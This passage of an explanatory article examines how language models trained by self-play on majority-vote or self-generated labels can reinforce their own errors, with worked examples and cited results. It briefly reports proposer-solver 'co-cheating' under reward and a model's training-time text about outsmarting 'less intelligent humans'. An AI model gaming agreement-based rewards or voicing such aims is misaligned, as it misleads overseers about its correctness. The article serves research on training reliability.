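# Self-play on self-generated answer labels: how language models come to reinforce their own errors, and what outside checks prevent

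## What is proposer-solver self-play, and who decides the right answer?

Self-play is a machine learning method in which a system improves by interacting with copies of itself, or with other systems that learn alongside it. Its most famous successes were in board games. AlphaZero, a program presented by Google's DeepMind laboratory in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied self-play to large language models, sometimes with a single model that alternately sets tasks and solves them.

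A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers improve these models at mathematics and programming by training them on problems with known answers, but the supply is limited because people have to write most of the problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) presents self-play, in which the model writes its own problems, as a way around this shortage. Most of the experiments covered here date from 2025 and 2026 and use models with about 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes them far smaller than the largest models in use.

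### Why a written question has no referee

In Go, the rules determine the winner of every finished game. Even if two copies of a program share the same weaknesses, a few lines of code can score their game correctly. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Propose, Solve, Verify* that self-play transfers poorly to language because the range of possible outputs is vast and the available checks on an answer are often weak.

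One possible problem is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9. The answer is 45, but the problem doesn't include it, so someone or something has to work it out. If the model in training does this, its mistakes enter the answer key. A natural mistake is to include strings such as 018, which gives 55.

The opposition between players is missing as well. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in the slides for *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, call the language-model version "not real self-play". It is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it has no Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They compare it to a curriculum that adjusts itself. A Go program with a bad habit meets opponents that win by exploiting it, whereas in most of these loops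 neither side is rewarded for exposing a wrong answer key. *J-Zero* (2026) does set the two sides against each other, but they compete over a score given by a third model.

### Proposer and solver

In a typical round of proposer-solver self-play, the *proposer* (which some papers call a challenger, questioner or conjecturer) writes a batch of problems. Some procedure then attaches a *label* to each problem, which is the answer that training will treat as correct. The *solver* answers each problem several times, earns a reward for every answer that matches the label, and trains on the rewards. The share of answers that match also determines the proposer's reward, so that the next batch stays near the limit of what the solver can do.

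Liu and colleagues add a third role, the verifier, which provides the feedback. They point out that when one model fills all three roles, the question, the solution and the feedback all draw on the information already in the model's weights. In their view, such a loop can still make progress by turning that information into a form that the next update can learn from. The loop gains new information only if it draws on an outside source.

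The proposer and solver can be one shared model or two separate ones. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles and changes only the prompt. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same base model and trains them separately. Huang and colleagues also tested a shared version on a model with 4 billion parameters. The separate pair's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds, while the shared model's peaked at 47.3 after one. In the first round, 63.4% of the shared model's labels were correct, against 71.0% of the pair's. Huang and colleagues suspect that the shared model is overconfident because it votes on the answers to its own questions. This is only one comparison on one small model, and Absolute Zero's shared model improved at mathematics with Python supplying the labels, so sharing can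 work. Separately trained copies are not independent either, because they start with the same weights and the same misconceptions.

### Learning from a group of sampled answers

Many of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In ordinary GRPO training, the answer key comes from outside the model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and rewarded final answers that matched the known correct ones. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

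For each problem the model samples a group of answers. Each answer receives a reward, here 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the label for the digit question is 45 and two of eight sampled answers match it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each matching answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. The update makes every token of the two matching answers more likely and every token of the other six less likely. A cap on the size of each step limits the change, and most versions add a penalty for drifting from an earlier state of the model.

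If all eight answers match, or none does, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard, or when the model's answers lose their variety. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step after all the system's other changes raised its AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

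A proposer that wrote only trivial or impossible problems would therefore leave the solver with nothing to learn from, and designers reward it for problems in between. If a share *p* of the solver's answers match the label, the variance of the rewards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at both extremes and largest at one half. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which this variance sets a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and an ideal one, and they aim their proposer at one half. A lower bound is a reason to try that target, though it does not show that the target is best, and other systems aim at harder problems:

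- R-Zero gives the proposer 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a penalty for repetitive questions.
- Absolute Zero gives 1 − *p*, and zero if every answer matches or none does.
- Dr. Zero, a system for training search agents that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, examined, samples five answers and gives (5 − *k*)/4 when *k* of them match, again with zero at the extremes.

For a problem that the solver matches once in five tries, the three formulas give 0.4, 0.8 and 1. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same idea to filter problems. A problem is eligible only if the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails it, and a different measure then sets the proposer's reward.

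The match rate measures correctness only if the label is right. A match rate of one half may come from a fair problem of medium difficulty, but it may also come from a badly worded question or a wrong label that half of the solver's answers happen to share.

### Where the label comes from

Running a program is an easy way to get a reliable label. In one type of Absolute Zero task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs it, and the solver has to predict the output. But a problem can have a correct label and still not be useful. Liu and colleagues cite the finding that the proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

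The usual check on a program is a set of unit tests, which try the code on a handful of inputs and can miss faults elsewhere. Wilf and colleagues use a proof checker instead. In their system, PSV, the proposer writes a formal specification, and the solver writes Rust code together with a proof. If the checker, Verus, accepts the result, the code meets the specification on every permitted input. But Verus can also reject correct code, and GRPO would then train the solver to avoid it, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on solutions that Verus had accepted.

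Outside programming, self-play systems have weaker external checks on their answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which retrieves texts from a large corpus and builds tasks with answers based on them. The paper also introduces R-Few, which shows the proposer human-written examples and mixes human problems into the training data. Other systems take the label from the model itself. Dr. Zero's proposer reads a source document, but whatever answer it writes becomes the label. R-Zero uses a *majority vote*, the solver's most frequent answer. J-Zero has no fixed label and relies on a *judge*, a model that scores an answer without a reference answer.

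| Source of the label | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's output | What the code returns for a given input | Whether the problem is worth learning from | Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues |
| Proof checker | That the code meets its specification on every permitted input | Whether the specification describes anything useful | PSV, by Wilf and colleagues |
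| Source document | That the answer rests on a text from outside the model | Whether the text is true, and whether the proposer read it correctly | SPICE |
| Human data | The answers to the human-written problems | The answers to the problems that the model adds | R-Few |
| Proposer's stated answer | Whether the solver's answer matches the proposer's | Whether either answer is right | Dr. Zero, the system that Chen and colleagues examined |
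| Majority vote | Whether an answer matches the solver's most frequent one | Whether the most frequent answer is right | R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues |
| Judge | Whether the judge approves of the answer | Whether approval follows the truth | *J-Zero* |

Yu and colleagues sorted existing self-play studies by subject and found them concentrated in fields such as code and mathematics, where verifiers are easiest to find. Mathematics only partly fits that description. A symbolic checker can compare an answer with a known result, but a problem that a model has just invented doesn't have one.

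### Agreement, correctness and collapse

*Agreement* is the share of sampled answers that match the label, and *correctness* is the share that are true. Suppose that five of eight answers to the digit question are 55 and three are 45, the correct answer. A majority vote makes 55 the label, so agreement is 62.5% and correctness is 37.5%. GRPO then gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, and R-Zero's formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 because the problem appears suitably difficult. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. Huang and colleagues, for example, call the share of answers that match the vote the solver's "empirical accuracy", although it measures agreement.

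Chen and colleagues separate the two with an audit after training, in which a stronger model works out a reference answer from the source document. They count *false agreement*, where the solver's answer matches the label and both are wrong, and *lost credit*, where a correct answer gets no reward because the label is wrong. If each question has one right answer, agreement minus the solver's true accuracy equals false agreement minus lost credit. Random label errors mostly produce lost credit, so agreement understates the solver's accuracy. Agreement overstates it when false agreement is more common than lost credit.

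*Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about video, using programs to compute the true answers. A majority vote over eight answers would have given the wrong label for 56.8% of the questions with the smaller model and 48.2% with the larger. Requiring all eight answers to agree would not have solved the problem, because the smaller model chose the same wrong option all eight times on 21.3% of the questions. R-Zero's votes on mathematics were much more accurate at first, so these figures are a poor guide to other subjects. Judges can mislead in a similar way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised the judge's approval without raising accuracy.

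*Collapse* means a lasting fall in real accuracy during training, often while the training reward stays high or keeps rising. In a *plateau*, which is milder, accuracy stops improving. Both terms describe results on problems with independent answers, because a reward that measures agreement can rise in either case. The literature also uses "collapse" for a loss of variety. DAPO, for example, uses "entropy collapse" for a model whose sampled answers have become nearly identical. Loss of variety may contribute to a fall in accuracy, but the two are measured differently.

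### What "collusion" means here

A proposer and a solver that grow more alike in their errors can look as if they have agreed on their answers. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "co-cheating" and add that the term does not imply intentional coordination. It can arise through ordinary updates towards higher reward. The solver trains on a wrong label that the proposer took from a document. When the solver later repeats the error on another question from the same document, the repetition counts as a match, which feeds into the proposer's reward and so into the next batch. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a related dynamic, in which the proposer's choice of problems comes to amplify a faulty signal in the solver's training.

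Deliberate collusion would require models that can tell the true answer from the false one and settle on the false one to earn reward. Evidence for it might be reasoning text that lays out such a plan, or hidden signals between the two roles. The experiments record answers, labels and rewards, which show joint drift but give no evidence of intent. Models do occasionally write alarming text. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote during training about outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". But Python computed the labels in that system, and the passage contains no agreement to pass off a false answer as true.

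## How does a model train on questions it wrote and answers it voted on?

R-Zero is a good system to follow because its loop has only three phases and other groups have rerun it. Huang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They train the proposer and solver as separate copies of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had little other training. Each round trains the proposer for 5 steps, builds a data set from its questions, and then trains the solver for 15 steps. The paper counts only the solver's steps, so the first round ends at step 15 and the third at step 45.

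### Training the proposer

The proposer receives a fixed prompt to write a new competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The prompt also calls for the final answer, but the algorithm does not use it.

While the proposer trains, the solver stays frozen, and its answers serve only to score the proposer's questions. The solver answers each new question ten times, and a majority vote sets the label. The question then receives the reward given earlier, 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the label. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers match. Because the label is always one of the ten answers, *p* cannot fall below 0.1, so a question that draws ten different answers still receives 0.2, while one that draws ten identical answers receives nothing.

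With this reward alone, a proposer that found one good question could keep writing it. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty. It compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and groups questions that are similar enough. Each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question in a group of 32 loses 0.25, and a question with no near-duplicate loses 1/128, or about 0.008. The final reward cannot go below zero, and a question without the required formatting tags gets zero. GRPO then makes the better-rewarded questions more likely.

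BLEU compares wording, so two questions that need the same method but describe different situations count as different. The penalty did not keep the questions diverse in a rerun of R-Zero reported in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, which shares some authors with the R-Zero paper. A score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose later only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs even when their content is no more varied.

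### Building the data set

After the proposer's five training steps, R-Zero freezes it and has it write 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and a new majority vote sets the label. R-Zero adds a question to the training data only if three to seven of the ten answers match its label.

| Answers matching the label, out of 10 | Agreement rate *p* | Proposer's reward before the repetition penalty | Admitted to the training data? |
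|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. It removes questions that are too easy or too hard to learn from, and it removes some bad labels, because very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the vote unreliable. By the same reasoning, questions with eight or more matching answers probably have the most reliable labels, but the filter discards them as too easy. It can also keep a label that only three answers in ten support, provided that no other answer has more.

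### Training the solver

The solver now trains on the admitted questions. It writes five new answers to each, and every answer that matches the stored label earns a reward of 1.

Suppose the solver answers the earlier question about three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9 ten times. Six answers are 55, two are 45 (the correct answer), and two are other numbers. The agreement rate is 0.6, the proposer's reward is 0.8 before the repetition penalty, and the question enters the training data with the label 55. In training, three of the solver's five new answers are 55 and two are 45. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each 55 gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each 45 gets about −1.22. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

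If 45 and 55 were swapped, so that six of the ten answers were correct, the calculation would be the same, because no step depends on whether the label is true, but the update would improve the solver. The method can still help on average, because a vote over ten answers is often more reliable than a single answer when the mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. The solver then learns to give on the first try the answer it would otherwise reach only by majority vote.

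The label stays fixed for the whole round, so the solver's preference for 55 can grow over its 15 steps without changing the answer key it is training on. After the round, the proposer trains against the updated solver and writes 8,000 new questions. The updated solver then votes on the answers, so any habit that the last round strengthened gets more votes.

### One model and four votes

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler loop built at Carnegie Mellon University. The proposer and solver share one set of weights, and the only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The solver answers each question four times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different. R-Zero's reward instead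 varies with how evenly the solver's answers split.

Chen and colleagues considered letting the proposer supply the answer along with the question. They rejected the idea because both roles use the same weights and are equally prone to error, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's. Part of that objection applies to their own method, since all four votes also come from one model. They acknowledge that without outside guidance, the loop cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

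One of the paper's examples shows how such a mistake could enter the training labels. After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which the paper presents as a sign that the problems were getting harder. The solver calculated the division as 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the four samples had dropped the decimals, 235 would have become the label.

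For programming, the loop replaces the vote with tests, on the grounds that checking a program is easier than writing one. The proposer writes five unit tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of them its program passes. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. The program is actually run, but the proposer still writes the expected outputs, so if one is wrong, the solver loses part of its reward for a correct program.

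The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one of them specialised in code. The test sets were 4,096 multiplication problems, 100 problems on linear equations, and 123 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained the solver with a *format reward*, which gives 1 to any answer in the required format, even if it is wrong.

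| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Format reward instead of the vote | 82.6% | 55.3% | Not applicable |
| Self-play, proposer never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Self-play, proposer updated every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

On multiplication, the format reward accounts for only 3.5 of the 15.7 points gained, so training on the voted answers clearly improved the solver's arithmetic. On linear equations, it accounts for 11.3 of the 16 points, which leaves a gain of about five questions on a test of 100. Most of the improvement on linear equations may therefore come from the model learning to present its answer properly. Training the proposer made little difference to multiplication and somewhat more to the other two subjects.

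Chen and colleagues averaged each trained model's score over three runs, using the best test accuracy each run reached within 100 steps. This slightly inflates every trained model's score and hides any decline after the peak.

In a further experiment, the model wrote 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were less varied than those the proposer wrote during training, and the solver learned less from them. Prompting for variety evidently worked less well than using a reward tied to the solver's current answers.

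### What R-Zero gained

The R-Zero paper reports in its abstract that its method raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the average rose from 42.58 to 48.06, according to the paper's chart of scores by training step. It then rose to 48.44 and 49.07 in the next two rounds. The paper's main table of mathematics results gives 49.93 after three rounds, which would be a gain of 7.36. The figures below come from that table, where each is the mean of seven benchmarks.

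| Base model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 46.42 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 52.68 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.23 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 36.60 | 38.52 |

R-Zero helped the OctoThinker models, which descend from Meta's Llama family, less than it helped the Qwen models. The gains also varied by benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose by 14.7 points on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, and by 11.6 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but fell from 10.3 to 9.6 on the 2025 AIME.

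In the "untrained proposer" runs, the solver trained on questions from a proposer that had not itself been trained. Comparing these runs with those that used a trained proposer separates the effect of practising on voted answers from the effect of choosing the questions well. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 7.4 points with a trained proposer and 2.4 with an untrained one, so choosing the questions mattered more. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points with a trained proposer and 3.5 with an untrained one, so most of its gain did not require training the proposer.

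R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero on all four models, even though Absolute Zero gets correct labels from Python. The tests were in mathematics, which R-Zero practises on, while Absolute Zero practises on code. Neither system has a clear lead, because the result also depends on who ran the comparison. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran both systems on the two Qwen models and two close relatives of the OctoThinker ones, using eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Absolute Zero was slightly ahead on three of the four models, for instance by 40.7 to 39.5 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Absolute Zero's mathematics scores for that model were close to those in the R-Zero paper, but R-Zero's were lower, at 72.6 instead of 79.6 on the MATH benchmark.

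The improvement over the base model is better supported. In the SPICE rerun, R-Zero averaged 4.7 points higher than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on the same seven mathematics benchmarks. *J-Zero* reports a rise from 44.31 to 48.36 for this model and from 45.44 to 51.20 for the 8-billion-parameter one, on a similar set of tests. Different research groups have therefore found a gain of roughly 4 to 6 points.

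It is less certain how much of this gain comes from better mathematics. Base models often lose marks for presenting their answers badly. Chen and colleagues' format reward isolates that effect, but no row in R-Zero's main table does. The starting scores show how large the effect could be. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, R-Zero's table gives Qwen3-4B-Base a score of 87.8 before training, while *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* reports only 72.6. After R-Zero training, the two papers nearly agree, at 92.1 and 90.6. The same training method therefore has an apparent gain of 4 points in one evaluation and 18 in the other.

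R-Zero trains models only on mathematics, but their scores on other subjects also rose. In the paper's table, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 26.34 to 31.15 on three general reasoning benchmarks, a gain of 4.81 points. The abstract reports a much larger gain of 7.54 points for general reasoning. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics problems, the results hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better in mathematics and the smaller one slightly worse.

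They also removed parts of the method one at a time, on the 4-billion-parameter model:

- Without the repetition penalty, the mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76 and the general average from 31.15 to 28.73.
- Without the filter, mathematics fell to 47.35 and general reasoning to 26.69, which is barely above the untrained model.

The penalty mattered more for mathematics and the filter more for everything else. The table gives only one score per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so the evidence that both parts help is stronger than the evidence for which matters more. The filter may help by removing ambiguous questions and bad labels, but the result would look the same if the benefit came only from better-matched difficulty.

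Voted labels can also complement human ones. Huang and colleagues further trained the checkpoint from the end of each round on mathematics problems with known answers. The best resulting model scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the human data alone for the smaller Qwen model, and 3.69 points higher for the larger. Mixing the two kinds of data in a single run helped less than using R-Zero first and the human data afterwards.

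### When the gains run out

When Huang and colleagues kept running the loop on Qwen3 models of several sizes, each model eventually got worse at mathematics, the smaller ones sooner. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at step 15, after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.12 at step 45 to 46.52 at step 60, according to the table that covers the most steps for that model. It still scored about 4 points higher than before training, but it had lost more than a third of its gain in one round. The labels also became less accurate over the same period, though Huang and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the decline.

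Model size is plausibly linked to how many rounds a model improves before it declines, but the evidence comes from a few small models in one family. The timing of the peak also varies. In the *J-Zero* experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined.

The decline also complicates the claim that R-Zero needs no external data. Its training uses no human questions or answers, but someone has to decide when to stop, and the agreement rate doesn't show when that should be. Huang and colleagues found the peaks by testing on benchmarks with known answers. In the *J-Zero* comparison, too, training ended when benchmark scores began to drop, and each method's result came from its best checkpoint. The published gains therefore depend on using external answers to choose the stopping point.

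## Why can training on the majority answer make a wrong answer permanent?

R-Zero writes new questions in every round, so a change in the solver's accuracy may come from the questions, the labels or both. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), a 2025 method, trains on a fixed list of existing questions without their answers, often the test researchers later use to score the model. As in R-Zero, a majority vote supplies the labels. The true answers exist but play no part in training, so researchers can check afterwards which labels were right.

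### When a vote picks the right answer

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each juror decides independently. If each juror is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and a larger jury does better still. If each juror is right less than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single juror, and adding jurors makes it worse.

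Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote over nine samples picks the right answer only if at least five of them are right, which happens about 27% of the time. The vote is therefore less accurate than a single sample, and adding more samples lowers its accuracy further.

| Samples in the vote | Vote is right if each sample is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each sample is right 40% of the time |
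|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 99 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one will usually win the vote if it is more likely than each of the wrong ones, even if it gets less than half the votes. A model that is right 30% of the time will usually produce a correct vote if its mistakes are spread over many different numbers, but a model that is right 45% of the time will usually produce a wrong one if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Whether a model's votes can serve as labels therefore depends on how its mistakes are distributed as well as on its accuracy.

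TTRL meets the condition of independence only in a narrow sense. Each sample is a fresh draw, so no sample influences another. But the samples all come from the same weights and tend towards the same mistakes, whereas jurors who reason separately may make different ones. Extra samples show more precisely which answer the model gives most often, but not whether it is true. If a model usually counts 018 as a three-digit number, it will usually answer 55 to the earlier digit question, and a majority vote over a thousand samples will produce 55 even more reliably.

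### How agreement feeds on itself

Voting alone doesn't change the model, but training on the winning answer makes that answer more likely to appear in the samples for the next vote. Suppose the leading answer starts with a probability of 60%. It wins a nine-sample vote 73% of the time, so most updates favour it. When its probability reaches 70%, it wins 90% of the votes, and at 80% it wins 98%. An answer with a small lead therefore gets a growing share of the updates, whether or not it is correct.

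He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how strong this effect can be. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer.) Their formula uses a number β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from an earlier state of the model. If the label stayed the same and training ran to completion, the best solution would multiply the probability of every text that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. If *p* is the majority answer's share before the update, its share afterwards is:

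new share = *p* · e^(1/β) ÷ (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real training step also raises the share, but by less. He et al. prove that the share approaches 100% at a geometric rate if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share.

They call the process *sharpening*. In the limit, the model gives only the answer it favoured at the start. The lines of reasoning that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities, and all others disappear. Sharpening therefore makes a model more consistent without teaching it any new methods. If the initial favourite is right, a single answer becomes as accurate as the majority vote. If it is wrong, the model stops giving the right answers it used to give some of the time.

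To see sharpening on individual questions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, one problem at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its most likely answer was right. In the other three, training did change whether the answer was right. The experiment rewarded low entropy, meaning high confidence in each text the model writes, so the result supports sharpening in general more than any claim about majority votes.

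Once a wrong answer dominates, training on the majority answer has almost no way to undo it, and in this sense the error becomes permanent. Suppose the model gives the false answer 95% of the time and the true one 5% of the time. In about 63% of votes, all nine samples agree, so there is no update. The true answer wins about one vote in 30,000. In most of the remaining votes, it appears once or twice, loses, and becomes even less likely. Training with a correct label from outside the model could reward those rare correct samples, but under majority voting they are marked wrong.

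### A race settled by sampling noise

The sharpening theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same during training. That is reasonable when one answer has a clear lead, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens when two answers are close. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and derives a *lock-in law*, a formula for the chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader and becomes the permanent majority answer.

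Near a tie, the two answers win votes almost equally often, so the expected push towards either one is close to zero. Each vote still has a winner, however, and the update favours that winner. A few lucky votes can open a lead, and the feedback then widens it. The law compares the initial gap between the answers with the amount of noise that the early votes add:

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ chance that *Z* is greater than gap ÷ (σ√η)

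Here *Z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, η is the effective size of a training step, and σ is a constant that summarizes the randomness of the votes. In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time, so the gap is about half the standard deviation of the noise. By the same formula, a gap twice as large would cut the runner-up's chance to about 15%, and one four times as large to about 2%. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the leading answer changed for the last time long before a typical run settled on its final answer.

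The formula includes the step size but not whether the answers are correct. Smaller steps average out the noise, which makes the initial favourite more likely to win. That helps when the favourite is right. But of the 500 multiple-choice questions that Hwang and colleagues chose for the smallest Qwen model, 113 had a wrong favourite and a correct runner-up. On those questions, the right answer can win only by overtaking the favourite, which smaller steps make less likely.

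The formula is exact only in the limit of small steps, and only if training can adjust each answer separately. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so an update to a third answer can also change the gap between the two leaders. This spillover was large. Without it, Hwang and colleagues could fit the observed outcomes only by inflating the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. They instead measured the connections between the answers before training and used them to simulate the race. They tested the forecasts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The forecasts, fixed before any training, predicted the winners better than a statistical model that had access to the outcomes. Their Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, was lower by 0.057 to 0.084. The forecast probabilities were still somewhat too extreme for the two smaller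 models and too cautious for the largest.

Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer later took the lead on any of them.

These experiments are narrow. Each answer was a single letter from a list of ten, with no written reasoning before it, and the training left out the cap on step size and the penalty for drift that most systems use. A model that writes out its working can reach the same answer in many ways, and a change in one step could bring back an answer it had almost stopped giving. Whether the lock-in law holds for such models is an open question.

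### The window in which the right answer can still win

Lin, Kuai and colleagues at Meituan (2026) studied longer answers in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They followed individual mathematics problems through TTRL with three models. For each vote, the model wrote 64 solutions, and 32 of them were used in the update. They recorded the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changed from one training step to the next.

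The flip rate rises early in training, while several answers compete, and then falls as each problem settles. On problems that ended with a wrong answer, the right answer often had substantial support early on. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the votes on these problems at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Its share of the samples was 41.1% while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. Lin and colleagues call the early period the *correct-answer extinction window*. It covered roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems. Problems that had lost their right answer rarely regained it. This is consistent with the multiple-choice result but weaker, since the multiple-choice questions showed no reversals at all.

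The damage varied greatly between models. The table gives results on MATH-500, where "lost accuracy" refers to problems that the model could solve at first but later answered correctly less often.

| Model | Problems that lost accuracy | Problems newly learned | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
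| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while learning to solve almost no new problems. It already had a stable right answer on 74.4% of the problems, and training made it give that answer more consistently. Llama's figures are harder to reconcile, because its average rose by 8 points although it got worse on more than half the problems, which requires very large gains on the rest. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise to problems the model could already solve. That is possible, but the exact share of problems affected is less certain than the finding that weaker models lose right answers. An average score can hide such losses because gains on other problems offset them.

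### How difficulty changes the odds

A model is least likely to prefer the right answer on hard questions, so false majorities should be more common there. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. After training, the scores fall with each rise in difficulty level, although they don't measure false majorities directly.

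| Difficulty level | Before training | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% |

If training concentrated the answers to each problem on a single value, as sharpening predicts, then the model settled on a wrong answer for about half of the hardest problems and one in twenty of the easiest. Before training, the model scored lower on the easiest problems than on level 4 problems, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. This suggests that part of the improvement came from how the model presented its answers.

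TTRL doubled the score even on the hardest level, but it lowered accuracy on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 52.1% to 48.6% on these puzzles. When Liao and colleagues gave more weight to votes for answers that a logic solver confirmed, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The model could evidently learn to solve the puzzles, so the fall under plain majority voting came from the labels.

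### Why early training can match true labels

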